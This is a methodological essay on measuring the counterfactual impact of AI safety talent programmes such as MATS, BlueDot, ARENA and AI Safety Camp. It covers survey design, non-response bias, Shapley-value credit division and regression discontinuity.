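Better wording can help respondents consider what would have happened otherwise, though it can't supply the missing comparison group. In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked respondents to list only factors that had raised their expected impact above the "default outcome" for people with similar abilities and backgrounds, such as siblings or school friends. This helps because respondents know what their siblings and friends actually did. But as the surveyors recognised, someone may have been more drawn to these ideas from the start than an otherwise similar sibling. And if the sibling became an accountant, that suggests something made a difference, but it doesn't show that it was the student group.

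A closer comparison would be with people who were equally interested in AI safety but missed the programme. An evaluator could ask, "Think of friends who cared about this as much as you did but did not join the group. What are they doing now?" Few respondents will know many such people, but their combined answers might start to supply the missing information about the second university in the example above.

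The 2020 survey also told respondents to expect a question about substitutes: "would another event have had a similar impact if this one didn't?" This question distinguishes important influences from necessary ones better than any of the four metrics, none of which used the answers. If half of the 82 people who named a university group in 2023 had said that something else would have done the same for them, the number who might have needed the group would fall to 41. An evaluator should then ask what the substitute was, because if everyone named the same small fellowship, it would not have had room for them all.

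People may find it easier to remember facts than to imagine how their lives would otherwise have gone. 80,000 Hours asked its users which of several statements were true of them when it influenced their involvement in effective altruism. A survey on AI safety could similarly ask people whether, when they started a course, they had already applied for jobs in the field or had friends working in it. Someone for whom both were true is less likely to be a new entrant.

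Another option is to ask for numbers. *Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals?* (McKenzie, 2018) surveyed entrants to a business plan competition whose winners received $50,000 on average. McKenzie asked winners to imagine that they had lost, and losers that they had won, and then to estimate the percentage chance that they would be running a firm, how many employees they would have and their monthly sales. The losers' expectations were reasonably accurate in at least some respects. But the answers did not correctly show which groups had benefited most, so a programme should be wary of using similar answers to decide whom to admit.

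Questions in this style would fit the formula well. An evaluator could ask, "If this course had not existed and everything else had been the same, what is the percentage chance that you would be working in AI safety today? If you would be, when would you have started?" If someone answers 70 per cent and says they would have started 18 months later, they count as 0.3 of a new entrant and 0.7 of a brought-forward entrant. The course has then added 0.3 + 0.7a, before any allowance for replaceability or better work.

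## Following up a programme's own participants

Coefficient Giving's surveys started with people who had done well and asked them to look back. A programme's staff can also record each participant's plans when they join, find out a year or two later what happened, and judge how much of the change the programme caused. This includes participants who went on to do something else, so it also gives a success rate. There is still no comparison group, so estimating the programme's effect depends on judgement.

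The most detailed published follow-ups cover people who took part before 2024. More recent figures tend to be single percentages with little explanation. Laura Thomas-Walters audited 17 programmes for *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none had set its measures of success before a cohort began.

### Recording plans at entry

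ARENA, a five-week course in London that teaches technical skills for AI safety research, shows why it matters what participants had already achieved before a programme began. Its staff surveyed all 26 people who completed its eighth round, held in May and June 2026, at the start and on the last day. By the last day, six had full-time jobs in AI safety due to start within four months, but all six had received their offers before the course began.

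Another six were in hiring processes when the course ended, and ARENA says two of these processes came about directly because the participants were at ARENA. Eight more were applying for jobs and five planned to. ARENA could therefore point to two possible jobs it had helped bring about, but no certain ones. Some of the others may well get jobs later because of what they learned, but a survey on the last day is too early to measure this.

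ARENA also asked participants how long they would have needed to learn the material alone. The average answer was 9.6 weeks, which suggests that the course saved them a little under five weeks. But one participant wrote that the main benefit was "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". Someone who would never have finished alone gained much more than five weeks, so an evaluator should also ask participants how likely they would have been to finish without the course.

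Among participants in ARENA's eighth round, confidence that technical AI safety was the right career for them rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10. Confidence rose less in the previous round, although its participants enjoyed the course more, rating their enjoyment 9.7 out of 10 compared with 8.8. Enjoyment is at best a loose guide to what a course does for people's careers. The last three rounds had 82 participants, including the 27 who attended in autumn 2025. Looking up all of them 18 months after they started would take a few days and would reveal more about their careers than the exit surveys can.

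BlueDot followed up its 2022 course about two years later. Of the 342 people it accepted, 18 already worked in AI safety, and 123 did by early 2024. Of the additional 105, 20 had shown no interest in such a career when they applied and 85 had hoped for one. The estimated effect of the course depends almost entirely on how we count those 85.

| How many of the 85 needed the course | People added | Share of the 342 | Cost per person added |
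|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 6% | £7,500 |
| Half | 62 or 63 | 18% | £2,400 |
| All | 105 | 31% | £1,400 |

The costs use BlueDot's figure of £440 per student, or about £150,000 for everyone it accepted. The top row excludes any benefit from helping some of the 85 start sooner. But even 20 may be slightly too high, because BlueDot claims only that most of the 20 needed the course. Jamie Bernardi, who ran the course, wrote in 2024 that people take a course because the subject already interests them, so the organisers will never know which later steps they took because of the course.

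The 342 are people BlueDot accepted, whether or not they turned up. In 2022 some group leaders reported who had attended and others ignored the form. BlueDot was right to count everyone, since excluding dropouts would have raised the success rate without any change in what the course achieved. But a few of the 123 may have hardly attended, and the course can't have done much for them. BlueDot now records attendance at every session, so a follow-up of a recent cohort could check whether the people who came most often were the most likely to enter the field. Even that would be weak evidence that the course helped, because the keenest students probably attend most.

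BlueDot advertises that 25 per cent of graduates of its current courses "land impactful roles within six months". Thomas-Walters could find no definition of an impactful role, no number of graduates and no method. LASR Labs, a London research programme, tells potential applicants that 90 per cent of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. The Talos Fellowship, which trains people for AI policy work in Europe, tells donors that 58 of its 83 alumni have gone on to similar work. The founder of ML4Good says that about 150 of its roughly 400 alumni now work in the field, which is close to BlueDot's rate for 2022. We can't tell from any of these figures how many people the programmes added to the field without knowing what participants were doing when they joined.

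After reading the audit in 2026, ML4Good's staff published an impact assessment that they had previously used only to apply for funding. They say it includes a response rate, an estimate for alumni who did not reply and the full cost of each outcome. They chose their outcome measures before surveying alumni, though not before the courses ran, and plan to add a comparison group for the next cohort.

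### Judging what the programme caused

Holton and Yagudin, of the consultancy Arb Research, used publications to measure participants' starting points when they assessed AI Safety Camp. They looked up 101 participants in the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which were all online and took place long enough ago for people to have published since.

They first found 21 people who had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one thing afterwards, not counting the camp project or any follow-on work. They then read about each person and removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, because these people might have been heading for such work anyway. This left eight people who had plausibly changed career because of the camp.

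The survey mentioned earlier, in which four of 24 respondents called the camp pivotal, gives another estimate. If the camp made no difference to any of the 225 people who did not reply, the estimate is four out of 249.

| Evidence | Who counts as a new researcher | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 21 of 101, with a first publication after the camp | 20.8% |
| Publications, after checking each person | 8 of 101, with a plausible change of career | 7.9% |
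| Survey, respondents only | 4 of 24, who called the camp pivotal | 16.7% |
| Survey, everyone invited | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

The highest of these is 13 times the lowest. Holton and Yagudin considered 7.9 per cent the most reasonable, and estimated with 70 per cent confidence that a similar camp would convert between 5 and 10 per cent of its participants. A camp for 100 people costs $60,000 to $300,000. Each new researcher therefore costs between $60,000 ÷ 10 = $6,000, at the lower cost and higher rate, and $300,000 ÷ 5 = $60,000, at the higher cost and lower rate. Their summary gives a narrower range of $12,000 to $30,000.

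The count of eight may be too high or too low. Some could have been students about to publish their first paper on AI with or without the camp. Some of the 13 whom Holton and Yagudin removed might have stayed in ordinary AI research if the camp had not interested them in safety. Counting publications also leaves out engineers and policy staff who do useful work without publishing. A first paper on AI does not have to be about safety, so a few of the 21 may never have entered AI safety.

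Individual cases are hard to judge even with more detail. One former participant credits the camp with their start in alignment. They had just left their job when it began, and spent four months learning and working on their project. They then attended two rounds of MATS and did independent work funded by grants. Leaving a job suggests serious intent, so they might have found another way into the field. But many people leave jobs to try something new and later go back, and the camp may have kept this participant from doing the same.

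Holton had expected to find that almost everyone was already on their way into AI safety, and was surprised by how many people seemed to owe their position to the camp. This makes the result a little more credible, although the assessment wasn't fully independent. The organisers commissioned it and commented on a draft, and two of Arb's directors had attended the camp. One was Yagudin, and the other is one of the report's examples of a typical researcher the camp produced. Arb disclosed all this and published the least flattering estimates along with the others.

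Some readers objected to treating several camps as one programme when their format, leaders and participants varied so much. Holton agreed this was a concern and had relied on the three online camps partly for that reason. The 7.9 per cent figure may therefore be a poor guide to camps held in person. One of Arb's directors, who attended in 2018, thought the encouragement he got there would have been much weaker online.

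A headcount also doesn't show how much work the new researchers will do. In the same discussion, Holton first assumed that each researcher would cost $30,000 and work for ten years, which gives about 333 years of research per $1 million. He cut this to about 75 years after discounting later years by 20 per cent a year and assuming that only half of the people become scientists. He added that a three-year delay before someone enters the field would halve the figure again. These changes did not affect the estimate of how many people the camp had converted.

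Participants' eagerness to take part is another clue to what they would have done without the programme. In MATS's 2024 survey of former fellows, 30 per cent said they would have come without any stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023. Thomas-Walters calls this possibly the most significant finding in the report, because people keen enough to do research unpaid are the most likely to have found another route into the field. This is plausible, but people may also be willing to work unpaid because they have no other route. It would have been better to ask what they would have done that summer if MATS had turned them down.

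### People who do not reply

The same MATS survey went to everyone from the first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Of about 157 alumni, 72 (46 per cent) replied. Among those who replied, 49 per cent had jobs or internships in alignment or control and another 29 per cent did alignment research independently, for a total of 78 per cent, or 56 people.

If none of the 85 who did not reply worked on alignment, the true share is 56 out of 157, or 36 per cent. If all of them did, it is 90 per cent. Neither is likely, but we cannot determine from the survey where the true share lies between them. If 90 per cent had replied and the same share of respondents worked on alignment, the range would have been 70 to 80 per cent.

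Missing responses probably make the results look better than they are. People who have done well have good news to report and may want to help the programme, while people who have left the field may not reply. The MATS report contains a small hint of this. Its statistics include one person who worked on "AI capabilities" (making AI more powerful), but its text lists three, because two first responded in September 2024, too late to be included in the statistics. These numbers are tiny, and one of the three described their work as helping start-ups that improve AI safety. But if late respondents differ from early ones, people who never respond may differ even more.

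Non-response also makes harm harder to find, because people whom a programme put off altogether have little reason to fill in its survey. MATS asked its alumni whether the programme had made any of their outcomes worse, which few programmes do. One said it had left them feeling they had no place in the AI safety community and had slowed down their involvement. Another said they would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, and was less than 70 per cent sure that this was a good thing.

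A common remedy for missing survey responses is to give more weight to respondents who resemble the non-respondents in traits such as age and education. The US Department of Labor (2022) warns that this may not remove the bias. Two alumni with the same degree may differ only in whether they found a job, and that may be why one of them replied. For outcomes that official records cover, the department describes a direct test, which compares the estimated effect for everyone with the estimate for survey respondents alone.

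AI safety programmes have no official records of what their alumni do, but staff can look them up on LinkedIn. Suppose that staff look up all 157 alumni and find that 50 per cent work in AI safety, compared with 78 per cent of those who answered the survey. They should report the 50 per cent, and should also be suspicious of what the respondents said about the programme's influence on them. BlueDot and AI Safety Camp have an advantage over MATS here, because their evaluators looked people up whether or not they had replied.

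MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies, mostly from recent cohorts. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), a collection of 31 short studies that names no author or publisher, analyses the results. It uses MATS's internal records of applications and mentors' evaluations and recommends how to choose the autumn 2026 fellows, so it presumably comes from MATS staff or someone working for them. It warns that the survey should not be read as unbiased, because engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply, and treats the results as an upper bound on the programme's impact.

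The survey asked alumni how MATS had helped them. The analysis concludes that connections and a stronger CV "dominate the list" and that people named skills less often. Its own table has skills in first place:

| How MATS helped | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Increased research or technical skill | 32 |
| Strengthened CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
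| Other | 6 |

The conclusion makes more sense if we add up the answers about connections and credentials, which come to 75. But the survey had three such options and only one for skills. If it had split skills into programming, experiment design and writing, skills might have had the higher total. The distinction matters for a counterfactual estimate because new skills increase the work the field can do, whereas a stronger CV may mainly help one applicant get a job ahead of another.

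Other results in the MATS analysis are difficult to interpret. Of the 106 respondents whose cohorts could be identified, about 95 per cent are listed at AI safety organisations and about 81 per cent at leading AI companies, so most must be counted in both groups. Someone on the safety team at a leading company might fairly belong in both, but it is unlikely that so many fellows do. The text gives a lower figure for AI safety organisations, ranging from 50 per cent to 80 per cent or more depending on the cohort. An evaluator should check how the analysis classified employers before relying on any of these numbers.

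A different problem with the publication figures is that later fellows had less time to publish. In one group from the seventh cohort, 75 per cent reported at least one publication since MATS, compared with only 33 per cent in a group from the eighth. A fair comparison would check on each cohort the same number of months after it started.

### From plan changes to peak years

80,000 Hours has been trying to measure its effect on people's careers for longer than any of these programmes, and has changed its method several times. By December 2013 it had found 107 "significant plan changes". According to 80,000 Hours' *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness*, a person's probability of pursuing a particular mission, cause or next step had to change by at least 20 percentage points to qualify. The person also had to attribute the change to 80,000 Hours, and staff had to be able to identify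 the new information that caused it. For example, reading an article might raise someone's chance of choosing medical school from 55 to 75 per cent.

A survey supplied 58 of the cases, and the rest came from a coaching evaluation, an earlier blog post and the staff's own knowledge. For ten cases chosen at random, staff wrote an account of what had happened and asked the person to correct it. This is a good way to catch misunderstandings and to avoid crediting a programme with a change that nobody can explain. But it can only show that 80,000 Hours contributed to a change, not that the change depended on it, since someone who heard an argument from 80,000 Hours might otherwise have heard it from a friend a month later.

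About a quarter of the 107 people knew 80,000 Hours staff personally, and the organisation thought it was more likely to have overstated its influence than understated it. It hoped to record new users' plans as a baseline, hire outsiders to do more of the evaluation, and run a randomised trial of its coaching.

It put the cost of each change at about £3,500, including what staff could have donated if they had taken better-paid jobs. To judge whether this was worthwhile, it assumed that people make a major career decision every four years, and counted only the 20 per cent shift:

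107 people × 4 years × 0.2 = about 85 years of work

It had put in 13 years of staff time and enough money to pay for about five more, so it had influenced nearly five times as much work as it had used. This ratio depends heavily on the method. Its rough calculation in 2017 counted 30 full years for every plan change, which for the same 107 people would give 3,210 years, or about 180 times the 18 it had put in.

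By the end of 2016, 80,000 Hours had recorded just over 1,500 "impact-adjusted" plan changes, giving more weight to those it considered more valuable. People who pledged part of their income to charity made up 8 per cent of that year's plan changes but 13 per cent after weighting, so a pledge counted about 1.6 times as much as the average change. The cost per change had fallen from £3,500 to roughly £1,000. 80,000 Hours may have become more efficient, but comparing the two figures is unreliable because it had changed what it counted.

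The same review shows how much credit can depend on whether people are asked about past or future giving. Fifteen large donors credited 80,000 Hours with 29 per cent of the money they had already given, and with 48 per cent of the much larger amount they expected to give over the next three years. It is easy to credit an adviser with donations one has yet to make.

80,000 Hours replaced the impact-adjusted count with two new measures in 2019. The more ambitious, the discounted, impact-adjusted peak year (DIPY), expresses a career change as years of work at someone's peak productivity, adjusted for the work's value and how far in the future it lies. The other, the "criteria-based plan change", requires that someone took a different job or graduate course, with at least a 30 per cent chance that they wouldn't have done so without 80,000 Hours.

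The second measure is much closer to a count of new entrants. In the 2022 user survey, 1,021 people said that 80,000 Hours had increased their impact, but only 266 of them met the criteria. If their probabilities were accurate, 80,000 Hours had caused between 80 (0.3 × 266) and 266 changes of job or course. Staff found 19 cases especially impressive and another 69 moderately so. The changes were in many fields, so the number of people who went into AI safety was smaller.

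The person who ran impact evaluation at 80,000 Hours until 2022 later explained that DIPYs took hundreds of hours to produce and lagged years behind the work. Different staff often gave the same case different ratings, and so did the same person at different times. Most of the evidence came from people's answers to 80,000 Hours' own questions, and outsiders could not see it. The evaluator did not rely on any single measure, and also looked at surveys by other organisations, data on how people used the service and opinions about the quality of its work.

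A researcher who assessed 80,000 Hours for potential donors raised the more basic objection that the result depends critically on the weight given to each kind of work. Suppose 80,000 Hours causes one person to spend ten years in AI safety and another to spend ten years in global health. If every year counts as one unit, the total is 20. If a year in AI safety counts as ten units, the total is 110. If the person in AI safety speeds up dangerous research, the total could be negative. A donor who disagrees with the weights will learn little from the total.

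Someone who had designed a similar measure for an animal advocacy organisation replied that it was still useful for internal decisions, even if outsiders disagreed with the ratings. That seems right, since the staff presumably accept their own weights. A programme should also publish the unweighted numbers for everyone else. This is easier for a programme that recruits only for AI safety, because it can report how many people it added and let each donor decide how much AI safety work is worth.

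### A procedure for the next cohort

The best time to ask participants about their plans is between acceptance and the start of the programme, because applicants have a reason to exaggerate their commitment if they think it will help them get in. Staff should ask whether each participant already works in the field, has accepted a job in it, has applied for one, or has a place on another programme. They should also ask each participant to estimate the percentage chance that they would be working in AI safety in 18 months if the programme were cancelled.

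Before the first session, staff should also write down what will count as success and when they will check. Thomas-Walters suggests full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, and recommends publishing a dated definition so that nobody can adjust it later. The definition should also cover unwelcome outcomes. Chris Clay gathered more than 600 profiles of people from nine AI safety fellowships and estimated that around 30 of them worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. A programme that counts every job at an AI company as a success would include those 30.

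Programmes can get high response rates with some effort. The World Bank's development blog describes a French trial of help for unemployed people in which 79 per cent answered a survey after eight months. The survey took ten minutes and could be answered online, by phone or on paper, though it probably helped that it came from the Ministry of Labour. ML4Good asks applicants to commit in advance to filling in later surveys. A programme can offer to pay people who have not replied, telephone them, and then search public profiles for the rest.

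Outsiders should then judge what each person would have done without the programme. Two people should assess each case separately, using the entry form, and the evaluator should report how often they agreed. Ryan Kidd of MATS doubts that independent evaluators are necessarily better than the default. He says that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the results, and that judging the value of AI safety work takes expertise that is hard to hire. Other commenters on *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* replied that a funder's private assessment is no substitute for one that others can check. Kidd's point about expertise applies mostly to judging the value of research. An outsider with much less expertise could judge well whether somebody was already applying for AI safety jobs before a course.

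The result should be a range. Suppose a course accepts 200 people, of whom 16 already work in AI safety or have accepted a job in it. Eighteen months later, staff have traced 192 of the 200 and found 66 in the field, including the original 16. The outside readers decide that 10 of the other 50 had no plans to work in the field when they joined the course, 25 had tentative plans and 15 were already applying for jobs.

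| Who would not have entered without the course | People | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Those with no plans | 10 | 5% |
| Those with no plans or tentative plans | 35 | 17.5% |
| All 50 who entered after the course began | 50 | 25% |
| All 50, and the eight whom staff could not trace | 58 | 29% |

The first two rows are probably the most useful, since people who were already applying for jobs are unlikely to have needed the course. Anyone the course helped to start sooner should be counted separately, with an estimate of how many months sooner. The eight missing people could change the answer by at most 4 percentage points, and the 25 with tentative plans by up to 12.5, so if the staff have time for only a few more phone calls, they should ring some of the 25.

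## Dividing credit when several programmes helped the same person

Several programmes can count Marius Hobbhahn, the founder of Apollo Research, as a success. Someone handed him *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. People he looked up to were already considering AI safety and nudged him towards it. In 2022 he began doing research on the side with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. He then paused his PhD and took part in MATS in early 2023, where he developed a research agenda and found the first members of his team. His MATS mentor, Evan Hubinger, and other people he talked to in the San Francisco Bay Area supported the idea of starting an organisation, and philanthropists funded it.

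In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Hobbhahn says that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". The same may be true of other contributors. He says that the personal grant settled his worries about money and a stable career, and that the start-up money "allowed us to try Apollo". If he would have stuck to his PhD without the grant, and nobody else would have funded Apollo, then both sets of donors were necessary for Apollo to exist. Hobbhahn himself was also necessary. The book is less likely to have been, because a student with his interests would probably have come across another copy.

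MATS lists the same claim about Apollo among its alumni's achievements. The claim came from a former fellow, quite possibly Hobbhahn himself, so it is not independent evidence. A founder of Timaeus, another research organisation, made a more modest claim, telling MATS that something like Timaeus's agenda would probably have existed anyway but that MATS brought it forward by more than a year.

If MATS, the Long-Term Future Fund and Apollo's first donors each report that they caused Apollo to be founded, anyone who adds up their reports will count three new organisations instead of one.

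### Two programmes and one researcher

Suppose a researcher took a course and then a fellowship. She may have needed both, or either might have been enough.

| | She needed both | Either was enough |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers with the course alone | 0 | 1 |
| Researchers with the fellowship alone | 0 | 1 |
| Researchers with both | 1 | 1 |
| Counterfactual impact of each programme | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of the two counterfactual impacts | 2 | 0 |
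| Shapley value of each programme | ½ | ½ |

When two programmes help the same person become a researcher, the field gains one researcher, but the programmes' counterfactual impacts may not add up to 1. If she needed both programmes, removing either one loses the researcher, so each has an impact of 1 and the total is 2. If either was enough, removing one changes nothing, so each has an impact of 0 and the total is 0.

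The Shapley value divides credit so that the shares add up to the true total. Each programme's share is the average of what it adds when the programmes arrive one at a time, taken over every possible order. When two programmes helped the same researcher, the second to arrive adds her to the total if she needed both, and the first adds her if either was enough. Each programme arrives first in one order and second in the other, so its share is one half in both cases.

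The method is the same for larger groups. Suppose Apollo needed all four of these contributors: Hobbhahn, MATS, the Long-Term Future Fund and the start-up donors. They could join in 24 different orders, and in each order the last to join would be credited with the whole organisation. Each is last in six of the 24 orders, so each gets a quarter of the credit. By contrast, the counterfactual impact of each would be the whole of Apollo, so their impacts would add up to four times what they achieved together.

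Programmes are complements if each makes the other more useful, and substitutes if each makes the other less necessary. One career can involve both. Adam Kaufman, who works at Redwood Research, told Bergal that Harvard's AI safety group was probably necessary for him to consider the field seriously. He also needed an internship at Redwood, "through MATS or otherwise", to get his current job. The student group and the internship were complements, while MATS and any other route to the internship were substitutes.

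Few programmes are strictly necessary or completely redundant, so it is more realistic to work with probabilities. These are invented figures for people who take both a course and a fellowship:

| | Substitutes | Complements |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of entering the field with neither | 10% | 10% |
| With the course alone | 30% | 15% |
| With the fellowship alone | 40% | 20% |
| With both | 50% | 50% |
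| Counterfactual impact of the course | 10 points | 30 points |
| Counterfactual impact of the fellowship | 20 points | 35 points |
| Shapley value of the course | 15 points | 17.5 points |
| Shapley value of the fellowship | 25 points | 22.5 points |

Together the two programmes raise the chance by 40 percentage points in both columns. Their counterfactual impacts add up to 30 points for substitutes and 65 for complements, whereas their Shapley values add up to 40 in both cases. As a substitute, the course has a Shapley value of 15 points, the average of the 20 it adds if it arrives first and the 10 it adds if it arrives second.

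### Shapley's rule

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*. He was trying to work out what the prospect of playing a game is worth to each player. Dividing credit for past achievements is a later use of the same formula:

Shapley value of i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

- n is the number of contributors.
- S is any group of contributors that does not include i, and |S| is the number of contributors in it. The sum covers every such group, including the empty one.
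- v(S) is what the group S would have achieved without the others, over and above what would have happened with none of them.
- The factorials give the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

In their lecture slides *The Shapley Value*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham explain that the Shapley value is the only rule that divides the whole total and meets three further conditions. Interchangeable contributors get equal credit. A contributor who adds nothing to any group gets none. And if the total is the sum of two separate results, each contributor's credit is the sum of their credit for each result, so a programme's credit for two researchers is its credit for one plus its credit for the other.

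These are sensible conditions for dividing credit fairly. But a funder who tries to maximise its fair share of the credit may not do the most good, and most of the argument about Shapley values in effective altruism is about this problem.

### The argument over triple counting

Joey (2018), in *Triple counting impact in EA*, compared effective altruism organisations to groups at the World Health Organization in the 1990s that separately estimated deaths from different diseases. In one low-income country, their figures for the four leading causes of death added up to more than the total number of deaths. Joey imagined a donor who gives $1,000 after contact with four organisations, each of which has spent $500 on people like her. Each can report raising $2 for every $1 it spent, although together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000. The four organisations that helped Catherine Brewer into AI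 governance could make the same mistake if each took full credit.

Someone from 80,000 Hours replied that it rarely claimed more than 30 per cent of the impact of a career change, and most often assumed it had brought the change forward by six months to four years. They argued that organisations' claims would therefore seldom add up to more than 100 per cent. This is a fair defence of 80,000 Hours' own figures, but a total below 100 per cent can also be wrong. In the table above, the substitutes appear to have added 30 points but actually added 40.

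*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* defends counterfactual impact and argues that the mistake is adding it up across contributors. In its example, Victoria hears of effective altruism through Giving What We Can and donates $1 million to charities recommended by another organisation. If Victoria and both organisations were all necessary, each has a counterfactual impact of $1 million. Their joint impact, compared with a world without any of them, is also $1 million. Each separate estimate removes only one contributor and lets the others react, so the sum of the estimates doesn't describe any possible world.

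The logic is correct, but some readers worried about how organisations would behave if they all pursued counterfactual impact. In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) uses one reader's example to argue that people should maximise their Shapley value instead. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P needs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good, while projects Q and R each need $1,000 and produce 10 units. If Alice and Bob both fund P, each can truthfully claim all 15 units, although they could have produced 20 by funding Q and R. Alice's Shapley value is 7.5 if they both fund P and 10 if she funds Q, so maximising it would lead Alice to the better plan.

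But counterfactual reasoning leads Alice and Bob to the worse result, in which both fund P, only if each expects the other to choose P. If Alice expects Bob to fund R, her $1,000 achieves nothing at P and 10 units at Q, so she will choose Q. The philosopher Derek Parfit described the same structure in *Reasons and Persons*, where two people each do the best they can, given what the other does, and together get the second-best outcome.

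Parfit (1984) also gave the classic argument against judging an action by one's share of the result. A hundred miners are trapped, and four people standing on a platform can save them. Four others are ready to go, and you could save ten different people on your own. If you join the rescue, your equal share is 20 lives, but the ten people die needlessly, since the other four would have saved the miners without you. In another version, only you and three others can save the miners, all four of you are needed, and you could save 50 people elsewhere. Your share of the miners is only 25, but if you leave to save the 50, all hundred miners die.

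*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism* overstates the case by calling the Shapley value the "indisputably correct" way to think about counterfactual value when people cooperate. The rescuers are interchangeable, so each one's Shapley value is an equal share of the lives saved. Anyone who compared that share with the number of lives they could save alone would make both of the mistakes Parfit described.

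Parfit first thought that we must sometimes judge an act as part of a set of acts. If five people stand on the platform when four would do, none of them makes a difference, yet together they save a hundred lives. He changed his mind in an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do* (1988). He argued that what other people will do is part of each person's circumstances, and that people who all want the best outcome can usually predict that the others will aim for it too. We can still say that a group could have done better together.

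One of Sempere's readers pointed out that if Bob has already paid his $1,000 to P, Alice can add 15 units by completing it or 10 by funding Q. A simple use of the Shapley value would credit her with 7.5 units for P and 10 for Q, and so favour Q. Another reader replied that this misuses the rule, because Bob's payment is now fixed. Alice is the only person left with a decision to make, so her Shapley value equals her counterfactual impact of 15. This resolves the example, but applying the rule elsewhere requires knowing whose decisions are still open. A third reader argued that when a large funder is deciding, other donors' decisions are nearly always still open, because those donors adjust their giving to what the funder does.

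### Who counts as a contributor

Shapley values depend on how the evaluator lists the contributors. In the Apollo example, MATS gets one quarter of the credit. If we list its organisers and Hubinger separately, and both were necessary, each of the five contributors gets a fifth. MATS's total share then rises from 25 to 40 per cent, though its work is the same. Adding a necessary co-founder would reduce everybody else's share.

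The split also depends on whether we count the researcher herself as a contributor. Without her, the course and the fellowship get half the credit each, whether she needed both or either would have been enough. If we count her as a necessary contributor, all three get a third when she needed both programmes. When either programme was enough, she gets two thirds and they get a sixth each.

The credit a programme gets can depend heavily on how contributors are counted. In an invented example from Sempere, a small charity spends $100,000 on reminders that get another 500,000 people vaccinated. If the government counts as one contributor, the charity gets credit for 250,000 of them, at $0.40 per person. If ten necessary government agencies count separately, the charity gets credit for only about 45,000, at $2.20 per person. Counterfactual impact avoids this problem because the reminders led to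 500,000 more vaccinations however the agencies are counted.

### Choosing a measure

An organisation or donor that decides alone and can't influence the others should use counterfactual impact, allowing for how the others would react. For example, if a fellowship closed, its funder might pay for places at another one, and some of its applicants would go there.

A funder who controls several programmes, or can plan with other funders, should compare whole combinations of programmes. Suppose each programme costs $12,000 per participant and an added entrant is worth $100,000, which makes each percentage point in the earlier table worth $1,000.

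| What the funders pay for | Net value per participant, substitutes | Net value per participant, complements |
|---|---|---|
| Course alone | $8,000 | −$7,000 |
| Fellowship alone | $18,000 | −$2,000 |
| Both | $16,000 | $16,000 |

If the programmes are substitutes, it is best to fund only the fellowship. A donor who relied on the course's Shapley value of $15,000 would wrongly keep funding it, since its counterfactual impact of $10,000 is less than it costs. If the programmes are complements, it is best to fund both. Two donors who didn't talk to each other, and who each expected the other to give nothing, would fund neither programme and lose $16,000 per participant.

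Counterfactual impact can also mislead funders who act at the same time. If either of two courses would be enough to bring a researcher into the field, each funder could correctly conclude that its own course adds nothing. If both then closed their courses, the field would lose that researcher.

Shapley values are more useful for reports whose figures will be added together, since they prevent double counting. But calculating them exactly means estimating what every possible combination of contributors would have achieved. Six contributors have 64 combinations, and the 34 items in Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey have about 17 billion. A funder that only wants the total doesn't need to divide the credit. It can merge its grantees' alumni lists, remove duplicates, and estimate how many of those people would have entered the field if none of the programmes had existed. A reader of Joey's post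 suggested a shared, anonymous database to stop charities counting the same donation twice, and recruitment programmes could keep a similar one for alumni.

It is also better not to ask people how much credit a programme deserves. In the same discussion, someone who had assessed policy groups for the charity Founders Pledge recalled asking the groups how much credit they should take for a change in the law. The groups gave answers such as 40 per cent, whose meaning was unclear. The assessor found it more useful to ask when the law would have changed without them.

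### Discounting twice

Dividing a programme's counterfactual impact among everyone who helped usually gives the programme too little credit. Suppose 100 people take both programmes in the substitutes example, and 50 enter the field. The course's counterfactual impact is ten people, which already excludes everyone who would have entered through the fellowship alone. The fellowship's is 20. If each programme halves its figure because the other also helped, they will claim five and ten people, or 15 in total, although together they added 40.

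In the formula for entrant-equivalents, an evaluator also should not multiply p_new by a share of the credit, because p_new counts only people who would never have entered without the programme.

*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* makes this mistake while arguing against credit shares. It describes an election in which the better candidate would bring $10 billion in benefits and wins with ten million votes, so each voter's equal share is $1,000. It then multiplies that share by a one-in-a-million chance of casting the deciding vote, which makes voting worth a tenth of a cent. Readers replied that you should use either the share or the chance of changing the result, not both. Someone deciding whether to vote needs the chance, which makes voting worth one millionth of $10 billion, or $10,000.

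## Comparing admitted with rejected applicants

Self-reports, case reviews and rules for dividing credit all depend on someone imagining what would have happened without the programme. Rejected applicants give a selective programme better evidence, because they wanted to take part and didn't. An evaluator can look them up a few years later to see how many work in the field.

Simply comparing alumni with rejected applicants is misleading, because selectors try to pick the people most likely to succeed. Suppose 70 per cent of a fellowship's alumni work in AI safety, as do 30 per cent of the applicants it rejected. The fellowship may have caused part of the 40-point gap, but the rest would exist anyway, because the alumni were already stronger researchers or cared more about the subject. Adjusting for grades and publications helps a little, but the selectors also used references and interviews,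 and nobody has a good measure of how much each applicant wanted the career.

A regression discontinuity removes most of the difference by comparing applicants just above an admission cutoff with those just below it. If a programme admits everyone who scores at least 70 out of 100, the applicants who scored 70 are probably very similar to those who scored 69. If 55 per cent of the first group and 45 per cent of the second later work in the field, the programme is the most likely reason for the gap. Few people score exactly 69 or 70, so the evaluator fits a curve to the results on each side of the cutoff and measures the gap between the curves at that point.

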